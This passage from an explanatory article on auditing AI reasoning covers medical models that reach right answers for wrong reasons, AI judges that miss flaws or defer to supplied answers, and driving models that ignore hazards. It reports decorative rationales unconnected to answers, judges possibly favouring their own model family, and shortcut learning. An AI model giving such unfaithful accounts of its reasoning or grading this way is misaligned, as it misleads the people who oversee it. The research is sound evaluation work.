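Two graders will agree on some rationales by luck. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two clinicians in the ECG study gave the same rating to 35 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations, or 87.5%. One rated 5% of them fully correct, 40% partially correct and 55% completely incorrect, and the other's figures were 5%, 37.5% and 57.5%. Two people assigning ratings at random in those proportions would agree 46.9% of the time, so kappa is (0.875 − 0.469) ÷ (1 − 0.469), or 0.76.

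Researchers usually call a kappa of about 0.5 moderate, 0.7 substantial and anything above 0.8 almost perfect. Even when graders agree fairly well, the fault rate can be very uncertain, because it depends on whether one grader's objection is enough to count a case as faulty. In *MamaReason* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the same 35 cases from a clinical language model. For one of the faults on their form, both clinicians flagged seven cases and at least one flagged 20. The fault's rate is therefore 20% if both must object and 57% if one objection is enough. The clinicians also rated each case's clinical acceptability from 1 to 5, and gave the same rating in only 15 cases.

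Reviewers in *MedEvo* agreed more on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.89) than on whether the reasoning was grounded in the image (kappa 0.70). In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. (These are plain percentages, not kappas.) A count of flawed rationales is therefore more reliable than a claim about where they went wrong.

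### GPT-4V's hidden flaws

The best-known estimate concerns GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from the NEJM's picture quiz. They prompted it to describe the image, then state the relevant medical knowledge, then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each responsible for one specialty, first answered the questions themselves. Then, using the official answer and explanation, they marked each section of GPT-4V's response correct, partially correct or incorrect.

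GPT-4V answered 169 questions correctly (81.6%). The physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. They found a flaw in at least one section of the rationale for 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers (35.5%). They faulted the image description in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

Those percentages correspond to 46, 21 and 15 flawed sections, so at least 24 of the 60 rationales had a flaw only in the image description. Counting only flaws in knowledge or reasoning would give a rate between 12% and 21%. In one flawed description, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, came from the same disease. Another response was closer to what most people would call a wrong reason, because GPT-4V picked the right explanation for a patient's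 abnormal pupils without giving a sound reason to rule out a similar condition with a very different cause.

The 35.5% includes every section marked "partially correct". For image descriptions, that label covered missed details and small inaccuracies that "do not significantly impact the overall interpretation", which many people would not count as bad reasons. The labels also don't reliably show how serious the reasoning flaws were. Jin and colleagues defined "incorrect" reasoning as severely flawed and "leading to an incorrect conclusion", so a grader who followed the definition literally could never mark the reasoning behind a correct answer as "incorrect", however bad it was.

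Most questions had only one grader. To check agreement, Jin and colleagues had additional physicians grade the 34 internal-medicine cases. Kappa was 0.470 for image descriptions, 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning, so agreement was lowest on image descriptions, the section with the most flaws. If two graders each faulted 27% of image descriptions, with a kappa of 0.47 for flawed against not flawed, both would fault about 17% of the descriptions and at least one would fault about 37%. The uncertainty from grader disagreement is separate from the sampling error from having only 169 correct answers.

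Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Weaker graders may have missed flaws, in which case 35.5% is too low. But only nine physicians took part and each graded a different specialty, so the pattern might reflect the questions rather than the graders.

### Other audits

Chau, Thu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Chatbot Responses to Text-Based Multiple-Choice Questions*, also separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Two dental specialists graded the rationales for 191 exam questions without images (kappa 0.83). They found flaws in the rationales for 14 of GPT-4's 125 correct answers (11%), 10 of Claude 2's 80 (12.5%) and 4 of Llama 2's 50 (8%).

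The weakest model, Llama 2, therefore had the lowest rate of correct answers with rejected rationales. It got only 26% of the questions right, about what guessing would score if each had four options, yet the specialists approved 46 of its 50 rationales for correct answers. They also approved the rationales for a third of GPT-4's wrong answers. Either the specialists graded leniently, or a rationale can pass while having little to do with the option the model chose.

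Other studies don't directly report how often correct answers come with incorrect reasoning, but the rate can be estimated from their results. *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (2025) tested language models on diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis, a joint disease, from patient data. The best model was right about 95% of the time, but medical experts judged nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. Even if the reasoning behind every wrong prediction was incorrect, the reasoning behind about 66% of the right ones must have been too.

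In the ECG study, the clinicians rated only 2 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations fully correct, so at least 18 of the 20 correct answers in the sample had flawed explanations. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the minimum is 8 of 20. These figures are weak evidence about competent systems, because GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66%, and always answering "no heart attack" would have scored 74%. Lee and colleagues also counted only "definite" as a positive answer, so some of the "correct" negatives may be cases in which the model called a heart attack probable. Flawed explanations would be unsurprising in those cases.

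Audits from 2026 come close to the measurement that Jin and colleagues made, but none repeats it for a current medical model. In a blinded test in *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared rationales from GPT-5 and a small medical model on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Using only correct answers is the right design, but a preference for one model's rationales doesn't show how often either model's are unsound. The *MedEvo* reviewers judged 88.3% of answers correct and 78.5% of rationales grounded in the image, so between 11% and 24% of the correct answers had an ungrounded rationale. However, the system had already repaired the rationales they reviewed, so the sample doesn't represent a model's ordinary output.

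*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure, with reasoning errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The models worked through 20 blood-cancer cases in three rounds, requesting one piece of information at a time. The error rate ranged from 1.7% to 26.7% by model, or roughly 1 to 16 evaluations out of 60.

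Claude Opus 4.6 did the grading in this study instead of human experts, and the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 entries. Two of the three models that tied for the lowest error rate were also Claude models, so the grader may have favoured its own family. How far AI judges can replace clinicians is also an open question. The 1,008 evaluations include wrong diagnoses as well as right ones, and the error count leaves out missed findings and incomplete investigations, which the study measured separately. The 8.8% is therefore not comparable with the 35.5% for GPT-4V.

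| Audit | What the graders read | What counted as a flaw | Share of correct answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V on a picture quiz | Any section less than fully correct | 35.5% |
| Chau and colleagues | Three chatbots on dental exams | A partly correct or wrong rationale | 8% to 12.5% |
| *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* | A language model on arthritis diagnosis | Incorrect reasoning | At least 66% |
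| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o on ECGs | An explanation less than fully correct | At least 90% of a small sample |
| *MedEvo* | Repaired medical rationales | Reasoning not grounded in the image | 11% to 24% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three 2026 models on physics problems | Any false step | 15.6% (1.3% if it undermined the argument) |

The tasks, graders and definitions of a flaw changed along with the models, so putting these figures in date order can't show whether models' reasoning has improved since GPT-4V. The physics study alone supports a figure of either 15.6% or 1.3%, and that gap is larger than most claims of progress would need.

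Better models also change which answers are in the sample. A model that newly gets 50 hard questions right adds 50 rationales about hard questions to the audit. If those contain more errors than the rest, the overall error rate rises even though the model reasons no worse on any question. To measure a trend, researchers would have to give old and new models the same questions, mix the rationales, and have the same graders mark them without knowing which model wrote which. They could then compare the models on the questions they all got right.

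### Rationales that played no part in the answer

Because graders see only what the model wrote, they will pass a polished rationale even if it played no part in the answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), which covers 14 language models on four sets of medical questions, suggests that such rationales are common. The researchers made clinically meaningful edits to the questions, such as reversing how severe a symptom was. In 72.9% of cases, the written reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer isn't always a fault, because two clinicians who checked 197 of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5%. The stronger evidence is that corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and that the models were no less accurate when they weren't asked for reasoning, so the answers mostly didn't need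 the text a clinician would have graded.

Graders may not have the full text of a model's reasoning. Of the 32 models in the blood-cancer study, 17 produced complete reasoning, six gave only summaries and nine gave none. Graders who see only a summary can miss errors that it leaves out.

### What rate would physicians show?

A flaw rate of 35.5% is hard to judge without a rate for physicians, whose explanations also contain flaws. Jin and colleagues had physicians answer the same questions as GPT-4V but left grading the physicians' reasoning to future work. None of the human comparisons below fills that gap.

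The closest study is *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues. According to *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), 21 senior physicians and 18 residents (doctors in specialist training) each worked through one of 20 cases in four stages, justifying their diagnoses at each stage. GPT-4 did all 20 cases. Graders used R-IDEA, a ten-point scale for physicians' written reasoning that gives credit for summarising the case, listing and ranking possible diagnoses, explaining the choice and considering alternatives. The median score was 10 for GPT-4, 9 for the senior physicians and 8 for the residents.

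The groups rank differently by error rate. MDedge reports that 13.8% of GPT-4's responses contained incorrect reasoning, compared with 12.5% of the senior physicians' and 2.8% of the residents'. The residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores but made by far the fewest errors, so a high score does not guarantee correct reasoning. The score may partly reward thorough writing, which language models are good at. The residents' figure is fragile, because 2.8% is only two responses out of 72 if all 18 residents completed every stage. All three percentages cover every response, not just those with the right diagnosis.

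Other comparisons report median scores, which can't be converted into the share of correct diagnoses with a flawed argument. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, residents had a median R-IDEA score of 7.0 and GPT-4 had 7.5. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes a trial in which blinded experts graded 50 physicians on diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 74% for physicians using conventional resources, 76% for those who also had GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

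Some evidence suggests that the human rate could be high. In *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012), four specialists reviewed the records of 247 patients with breathlessness, treated by 72 physicians in five Dutch hospitals. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, the reviewers found faulty reasoning in the majority of cases and errors that harmed the patient in 11%, so faulty reasoning was evidently common even when no harm followed. But they were reviewing records of real care, where a fault can be a test that nobody ordered, rather than short written answers to a quiz.

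Experts' written arguments don't always pass review either. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), medical professionals checked reference reasoning meant for testing AI systems. They judged 17.7% of the expert-written reasoning erroneous, compared with 5.3% of the AI-generated reasoning. A good deal of human work would therefore fail a standard of zero errors. The comparison doesn't show that the experts reason worse than AI, because the two groups consisted of different records.

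It would not be hard to have physicians answer the quiz questions in the same three sections as GPT-4V, then have graders mark both sets of rationales without knowing who wrote them. If the graders found flaws in the rationales for 30% of the physicians' correct answers, most of GPT-4V's 35.5% would reflect a strict standard, whereas a figure of 5% for physicians would mean that most of it reflected a real weakness in the model. The rationales would need to be similar in length and style, since a busy physician might write two lines where a model writes two paragraphs.

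## Using AI models to audit reasoning

Expert audits are slow, so researchers often have an AI judge grade the reasoning instead. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts took an average of 3,708 minutes, or about 62 hours, to grade a set of medical rationales. An AI judge took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents.

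A wrong-reason rate covers only correct answers. A judge that can detect only wrong answers would therefore pass every rationale in the sample, and the auditor would report a rate of zero whatever the true rate was.

### Setting up a judge

The judge needs the case, the rationale split into numbered steps, and a definition of an error. The prompts in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study are a good model. The researchers asked the judge whether any step contained a false claim, which step contained the first one, how likely an error was on a scale from 0 to 100, and what the error was, in one sentence. A false claim counted as an error even if the solution later corrected it, but a missing proof did not.

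The judge should read the whole rationale at once. When Yeadon and colleagues showed their judges one step at a time, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 64% to 61%. A false alarm at any step was enough to flag the whole solution, so the judges were more likely to flag long solutions wrongly.

A clinical judge also needs the evidence that the rationale describes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) copied correct runs by AI agents in a simulated health-records system and planted one error in each copy, which gave 416 faulty runs. Many of the errors, such as skipping the laboratory check that should come before a drug order, left the final answer unchanged. Judges given only the final answer could not detect these errors, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs.

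Ghafouri measured how much more often a judge flagged a faulty run than its correct original. This gap widened by 39 percentage points when judges could read the system's responses, such as laboratory results, as well as the agent's actions. Adding the agent's own reasoning produced no further gain overall and reduced detection of misreported clinical values by 18 points. A judge that reads a rationale without the underlying record can check whether the rationale is consistent, but not whether the values it cites, such as a potassium level, match the patient's.

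### What an expert's rationale adds

Zhou and colleagues built MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions without images. Two physicians annotated each question, with a third to settle disagreements, and the experts wrote out the reasoning steps that lead to the answer. Twelve language models then answered the questions with rationales. For each rationale, experts counted the steps they considered necessary and how many of those the model had included:

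reasoning score = (necessary steps present in the rationale) ÷ (all necessary steps).

The researchers tried to reproduce these scores in two ways, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the first, the judge received the experts' written steps one at a time and decided whether the rationale supported each. In the second, it estimated for itself how many steps the question needed and how many the rationale covered.

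| | With the expert's steps | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' scores, by model | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (1 is perfect) | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Average scores awarded, by model | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The judge without the expert's steps scored the reasoning far too high. It gave the weakest model 0.82, while the experts' averages for the models ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. This judge had the answer to each question, so the answer alone was evidently not enough to grade the reasoning.

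Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same rationales and expert steps to ten judges, the larger models gave average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models gave 0.70 to 0.89.

This is good evidence that a judge can recognise an expert's steps in another text, but weaker evidence that it can estimate a wrong-reason rate, because the score measures how fully a rationale covers those steps. A rationale that includes every expert step and an invented biopsy result would get a full score, while a sound argument that uses different steps could get a low one. The experts gave MedGemma-27B the highest reasoning score, 0.76, but it answered only 38% of the questions correctly. The correlations also combine correct and incorrect answers, so they don't show how well the judge does on correct ones. The 52 minutes exclude the time experts spent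 writing the reference steps, and an auditor would need new reference steps for every new set of cases.

### Detecting errors behind correct answers

The most direct test of judges on correct answers uses 237 solutions to physics, not medical, questions, collected by Yeadon and colleagues. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (15.6%) contained an error, but only two (1.3%) contained an error that undermined the argument. One of those two was for the violin question. The other question asked how many values in a physical model lie below 14. The solution wrongly claimed that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

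Eight judge models, from the small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, looked for errors in all 237 solutions. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written a third of the solutions itself. The judges worked once without the reference answer and once with it. In the second case, the prompt described the answer as known to be correct and warned that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. The published results imply roughly these averages:

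| Share of solutions flagged | Without the answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 65% | 95% |
| Correct answer, with an error in the reasoning | 52% | 44% |
| Correct answer, no error | 35% | 24% |

Supplying the answer raised detection by 29.9 points on solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but contained an error, detection fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% interval for the change from −19.6 to +3.0. This is no evidence of an improvement, and 24 solutions are too few to establish a decline.

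The difference arises because a judge can tell that a solution with a wrong answer contains an error by comparing that answer with the correct one, without following the working. When the answer is right, the judge has to check the argument. An audit of right answers reached for wrong reasons consists entirely of such cases.

Scoring solutions with correct and incorrect final answers together makes it hard to see whether judges can find faulty reasoning behind correct answers. Supplying the answer raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 64% to 80% across all solutions, but only from 58.6% to 59.7% on solutions with correct answers. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 89% across all solutions without catching any of the 24 errors behind correct answers.

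An average judge not given the answer would flag about 12 of the 24 flawed solutions and 45 of the 130 sound ones, so nearly four in five flags would be false alarms. An auditor who reported these flags as the error rate would put it at 37% (57 of 154), more than double the true figure of 15.6%.

Some judges were much better than average. Without being given the answer, Fable 5 flagged 73% of all flawed solutions and wrongly flagged only 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity of the eight judges, at 97%, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the sound solutions.

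The physics labels also have weaknesses. Yeadon and colleagues knew the reference answers when they decided which solutions contained errors, so they may have missed subtle errors behind correct answers. The lead author also had to settle 16 of the 24 labels.

### When the supplied answer is false

Yeadon and colleagues next kept the solutions the same and changed only the answer they gave to seven of the judges. They took 82 solutions with a wrong answer and told the judges that this answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Fable 5, the strongest judge in the earlier test, flagged 83% without an answer and 19% with the false one.

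Judges given the false answer often passed solutions even when they had already found the error. In 177 cases, a judge working without an answer had identified the exact step where a solution first went wrong. The same judges passed 1% of these solutions when given the true answer and 55% when given the false one.

The effect also worked in the other direction when the researchers took 50 solutions without errors and told the judges that a different, incorrect answer was right. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the judge identified a particular intermediate step as wrong. A specific criticism from a judge therefore doesn't guarantee that it has found an error. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes extreme cases in which all five judges gave zero marks to a fully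 correct response because it differed from an incorrect reference solution.

Yeadon and colleagues point out that it isn't irrational to defer to a reliable answer. But they judged the official answer incorrect or physically unsound for 16 of the 99 benchmark questions they examined closely. If a model repeats a mistaken official answer, an auditor will count it as correct, and a judge given the same answer key will tend to approve the reasoning. Auditors should therefore run the judge without the answer first and treat any run with the answer as a separate result.

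### How judges do on clinical reasoning

Results on UroReason, the set of urology cases introduced in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, suggest that AI judges are too lenient with medical prose. Eight models judged 305 segments of reasoning that physicians had labelled. They passed 82% to 99% of the correct segments but flagged only 4% to 43% of the problem ones. GPT-5.4-mini flagged the most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 41%. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 70% of faulty steps in olympiad mathematics but only 28% of problem segments in urology.

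Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, because the problem segments include hedged and partly true statements, some of which a judge could reasonably pass, as well as incorrect ones. But Qwen3-30B passed 96% of the correct segments and 96% of the problem segments, so its verdicts did not separate the two.

The same researchers propose a stricter method. A language model decides only whether earlier segments support a later one, and an algorithm then checks whether each segment's support leads back to the facts of the case. The best version flagged 64% of the problem segments, but also 48% of the correct ones. The researchers rank it above the direct judges on a harmonic mean, which penalises lopsided results, but on balanced accuracy it scores 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 65%.

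Judges did better on errors planted by researchers. *MedPRMBench* contains 6,500 pairs of sound and corrupted medical rationales, which physicians reviewed. In one corrupted rationale, the model invents a blood-test result, relies on it in later steps, and still reaches the correct diagnosis of an ovarian tumour. GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of the faulty steps in the corrupted rationales and passed 74% of the correct ones. On 700 cases where the errors were minor and the answer was unchanged, its combined score was only 2.6 points lower than on the full set. The planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, since they affect about a third of the steps in a corrupted rationale.

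Omissions are harder for a judge to notice than false statements. In *MedPRMBench*, a small model trained specifically to detect the benchmark's errors found 97.5% of the altered numbers. It found only 53% of the steps that skipped a prerequisite, such as checking kidney function before a scan that uses contrast dye, and 69% of those that left out a safety check.

Weak judges may pass a wrong answer even when they have been given the right one. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 142 responses about rare diseases that physicians had marked as failures. The judges had the full case, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis, but GPT-4o-mini still passed 48% of the responses, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, passed every one it scored. All four judges were small or old, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current models. They do show that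 medical training doesn't make a model a careful examiner. In Ghafouri's experiment, too, MedGemma did worse than the general-purpose model of the same size and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses.

AI judges agree with doctors more often when the task is narrow. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with doctors (kappa 0.852) on sorting answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as checking documentation, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Doctors' agreement with one another was only 0.57 to 0.73 on the complex tasks, so some of their disagreement with AI judges comes from cases on which doctors also differ.

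Judges are probably lenient partly because they accept steps that sound plausible. In *C2-Faith* (2026), when the judge o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step in a mathematical argument, it tended to write that the step followed without testing it. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that left out a rule it needed. Several judges passed the proof, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. Clinical rationales often leave out steps, and a judge that fills the gaps with correct medical knowledge will approve arguments that the model never made.

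### Validating a judge on correct answers

An auditor can use the following checklist before relying on a judge:

1. Draw correct answers at random and have experts grade the rationales without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 15.6% are flawed, as in the physics study, experts will need to grade about 640 to find 100 flawed ones. With only 24 flawed rationales, a judge that catches half of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 29% to 71%.

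2. Report sensitivity and specificity on these answers instead of overall agreement. If 10% of rationales are flawed, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found that judges caught between 13% and 90% of the errors in German letters to patients. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest agreement with experts.

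3. Break the results down by type and severity of flaw. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a medical judge against physicians separately for each criterion. A judge that finds wrong doses may miss skipped checks, and one that finds many slips may miss the few errors that undermine the argument.

4. Compare the judge's reasons with the experts' reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), when a judge and a clinician both called a chatbot's answer complete, their reasons had nothing in common in 49% of cases. The judges in the physics study, working without the answer, named the correct first faulty step in only 26% of flawed solutions.

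5. Add planted errors that leave the answer correct, and keep the original of each rationale for comparison. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives a prompt that asks a model to answer correctly but justify the answer with a wrong explanation, without hinting that anything is amiss. Include omissions as well as false statements, and report these results separately from those on natural errors.

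6. Add control edits, such as reordering a list of findings or writing 4.0 for 4, to measure how often the judge reacts to a harmless change.

7. Run the judge on the same rationales with no answer, with the correct answer and with a false one. If the verdicts change a lot, the judge is checking the conclusion more than the argument.

8. Repeat some of the verdicts, and try judges from other developers in case a judge favours models from its own family. Ghafouri's judges gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time when asked again. Don't expect a panel to solve the problem: combining six judges raised the gap between faulty and correct runs only from 81 points, for the best single judge, to 85, because the judges made many of the same mistakes.

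9. Correct the final count for the judge's measured errors, and have experts read a sample of both flagged and passed rationales. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right. At 5%, the figure would be 63%. Repeat the validation whenever the judge, its prompt or the kind of case changes.

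## Testing driving models

A driving model outputs a path, usually a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. On recorded drives, testers call a path right if it stays close to the one the human driver took and doesn't run into anything. They measure the average distance in metres between the two paths, and the collision rate, which is the share of paths that overlap another road user. A model can do well on both measures just by continuing the car's recent motion.

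### Carrying on as before

In most recorded driving, continuing straight ahead is correct. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of nuScenes, a widely used collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, is driving straight ahead. They trained a small network on the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command, without camera images. Its paths were on average 0.35 m from the recorded ones, with a collision rate of 0.37%. UniAD, a leading planner that also used camera images, scored 0.46 m and 0.37%. Even a fixed rule of driving straight at the current speed scored 0.83 m and 1.08%.

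The same researchers blanked every camera feeding another planner, VAD. The planner could no longer detect anything, but its paths were nearly as good as before. When they changed the speed it received, its paths changed a great deal. An extra measure, how often paths crossed the edge of the road, did distinguish the blind network from UniAD (2.93% versus 1.59%).

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, had already explained how a model that learns by copying people picks up such shortcuts. In their example, a network learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake only when the light is on. They also cited an experiment in a realistic video game. A model that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator's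 driving better than a model without them, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the model learns to repeat the previous action.

Speed is also legitimate evidence, because planning a stop requires knowing how fast the car is going. It becomes a bad reason when it would lead the model to keep driving whatever lay ahead. Recordings rarely show whether a model has this fault, because human drivers avoid the situations that would reveal it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found only a handful of frames in the nuScenes dataset in which a moving car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. Testers therefore have to create the hazard.

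### Adding a hazard

Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that writes a short piece of reasoning and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They chose 273 moments from recorded drives in which a stationary object was 8 to 45 m ahead. Only 2.5% of the model's paths entered the object's space. They also built scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an obstacle in the car's lane 8 to 30 m ahead, and made an otherwise identical copy of each scene without the obstacle. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of paths entered its space.

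These two percentages come from different situations, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. The recorded objects were mostly cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so the model could score well by driving on. The gap shows that a good score on recordings is weak evidence that a model will brake when it needs to. Some of the simulated collisions were also unavoidable. When the researchers forced the model to brake for the obstacle's exact position, 14.5% of paths still entered the obstacle's space, all in scenes where it was only 8 m away.

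A simple probe could detect from the model's image features whether an obstacle was present, with an AUC of 0.998, but this information had too little influence on the path. At 8 m, most paths slowed almost to a stop but still ran into the obstacle.

Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips to find out what determined the plan instead. Removing the history of the car's motion changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. This alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a good driver would also need to know the car's speed and might have little to brake for in those clips. They also report that on the 273 recorded moments, the planned distance rose with the car's speed (a correlation of 0.645) but had almost no correlation with the distance to the object (0.009). A careful driver passing parked cars would show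 the same pattern. The paired hazard scenes are better evidence, because a careful driver would have behaved differently in the two versions.

The car might correct a flawed planned path as it got closer, so the researchers ran two closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that uses 3D reconstructions of real drives. In the first, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in 24 scenes. The model had a frontal collision in 6 scenes without the vehicle and in 19 with it, although gentle braking would have been enough to stop.

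The second test used a car that was already ahead in the recording and changed only whether that car kept driving or stopped. When the car kept driving, the model never hit it. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake for the stopped car, it slowed by about 2 m/s but hit the car in 13.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with images from real drives. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into 4,273 scenes, at a point the real car reached half a second to two seconds later. They then scored two paths against the inserted object, one planned with the object visible and one without it. A model that ignores the object gets the same score for both.

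The best result came from Alpamayo-1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. Seeing the pedestrian raised its share of safe paths by 36 percentage points, but 62% of its paths were still unsafe. Four of the other five models gained at most 6 points with any object at any distance. Excluding cases where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the gains.

A driving model can score higher on a standard benchmark while reacting less to a stationary car ahead. ReCogDrive, one of the six models, has three published versions from successive stages of training. Its benchmark score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then to 90.8. At speeds below 20 km/h, the gain from seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then to 3.3.

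A test that counts only collisions can also reward bad driving. When Cercola and colleagues fed VaVAM, a model that plans from video, the same frame over and over, its paths no longer entered the obstacle's space at all because they had become too short to reach it. An auditor should also check that the car makes progress and stays on the road.

### How far to trust edited scenes

The test would overstate the danger on real roads if a model ignored an inserted pedestrian because the picture looked wrong, and understate it if the model learned to brake for the visual traces of editing. Theodoridis and colleagues concede that their objects are not fully photorealistic. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of them in the front-camera images, so they were at least easy to recognise.

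The most convincing checks do not edit the image. Theodoridis and colleagues selected 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead and changed only the speed they reported to the model, so that its car appeared to be heading for a collision. An early version of ReCogDrive produced a safe path in 6.8% of these tests. A version retrained on edited scenes did so in 54.2%, so many of the early version's collisions were avoidable, though some probably were not. Since ReCogDrive receives only a single frame, the false speed did not contradict anything in the image. Cercola and colleagues' test with the stopping car is also fairly safe from the objection that the input was unrealistic, because the car was already in the reconstructed scene.

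Removing an object raises the opposite problem, because a leftover shadow or the glow of a brake light can still reveal it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate the output of three removal tools. The best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the others 3.40 and 3.65. The researchers then discarded any edited scene in which traces of the object remained. An auditor who skipped this step could conclude that a model ignores what it sees when the fault lies in the edit.

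Some of Alpamayo-1.5's failures in CARLA may come from the simulator's graphics, because the model learned from real camera footage. The graphics are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the model also failed in reconstructions of real drives and in edited photographs. However, much of the evidence concerns the Alpamayo family, which *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes as the common testbed for research on whether driving models' reasoning is faithful. The results may not carry over to the systems that companies run on public roads.

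### Making the same model brake

A driving model that detects a hazard and still hits it may be unable to generate a braking path, or may be able to but give the hazard too little weight. Cercola and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using sampling-time guidance, which changes how the model generates a path without retraining it.

Alpamayo-1.5 starts from random noise and refines it into a path over several steps. At each step, guidance pushes the path back if it goes beyond a safe stopping distance:

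safe stopping distance = distance to the obstacle's centre − half the obstacle's length − distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper − a safety buffer.

Guidance based on the obstacle's exact position cut the share of paths entering the obstacle's space from 58.1% to 14.5%. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The model could therefore already produce a braking path, but the hazard had too little influence on its plan.

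Guidance is less proven as a repair. In the closed-loop test, the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and kept guidance switched on, whereas a real car would have to determine both that position and when to brake. When they estimated these from the model's image features, the share of paths entering the obstacle's space at six new CARLA sites fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. But the estimator did not work on the AlpaSim scenes. Even after the researchers refitted it on those scenes, it was poor at telling stopped cars from moving ones, so it could make the car brake for ordinary traffic.

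### Editing the written reasoning

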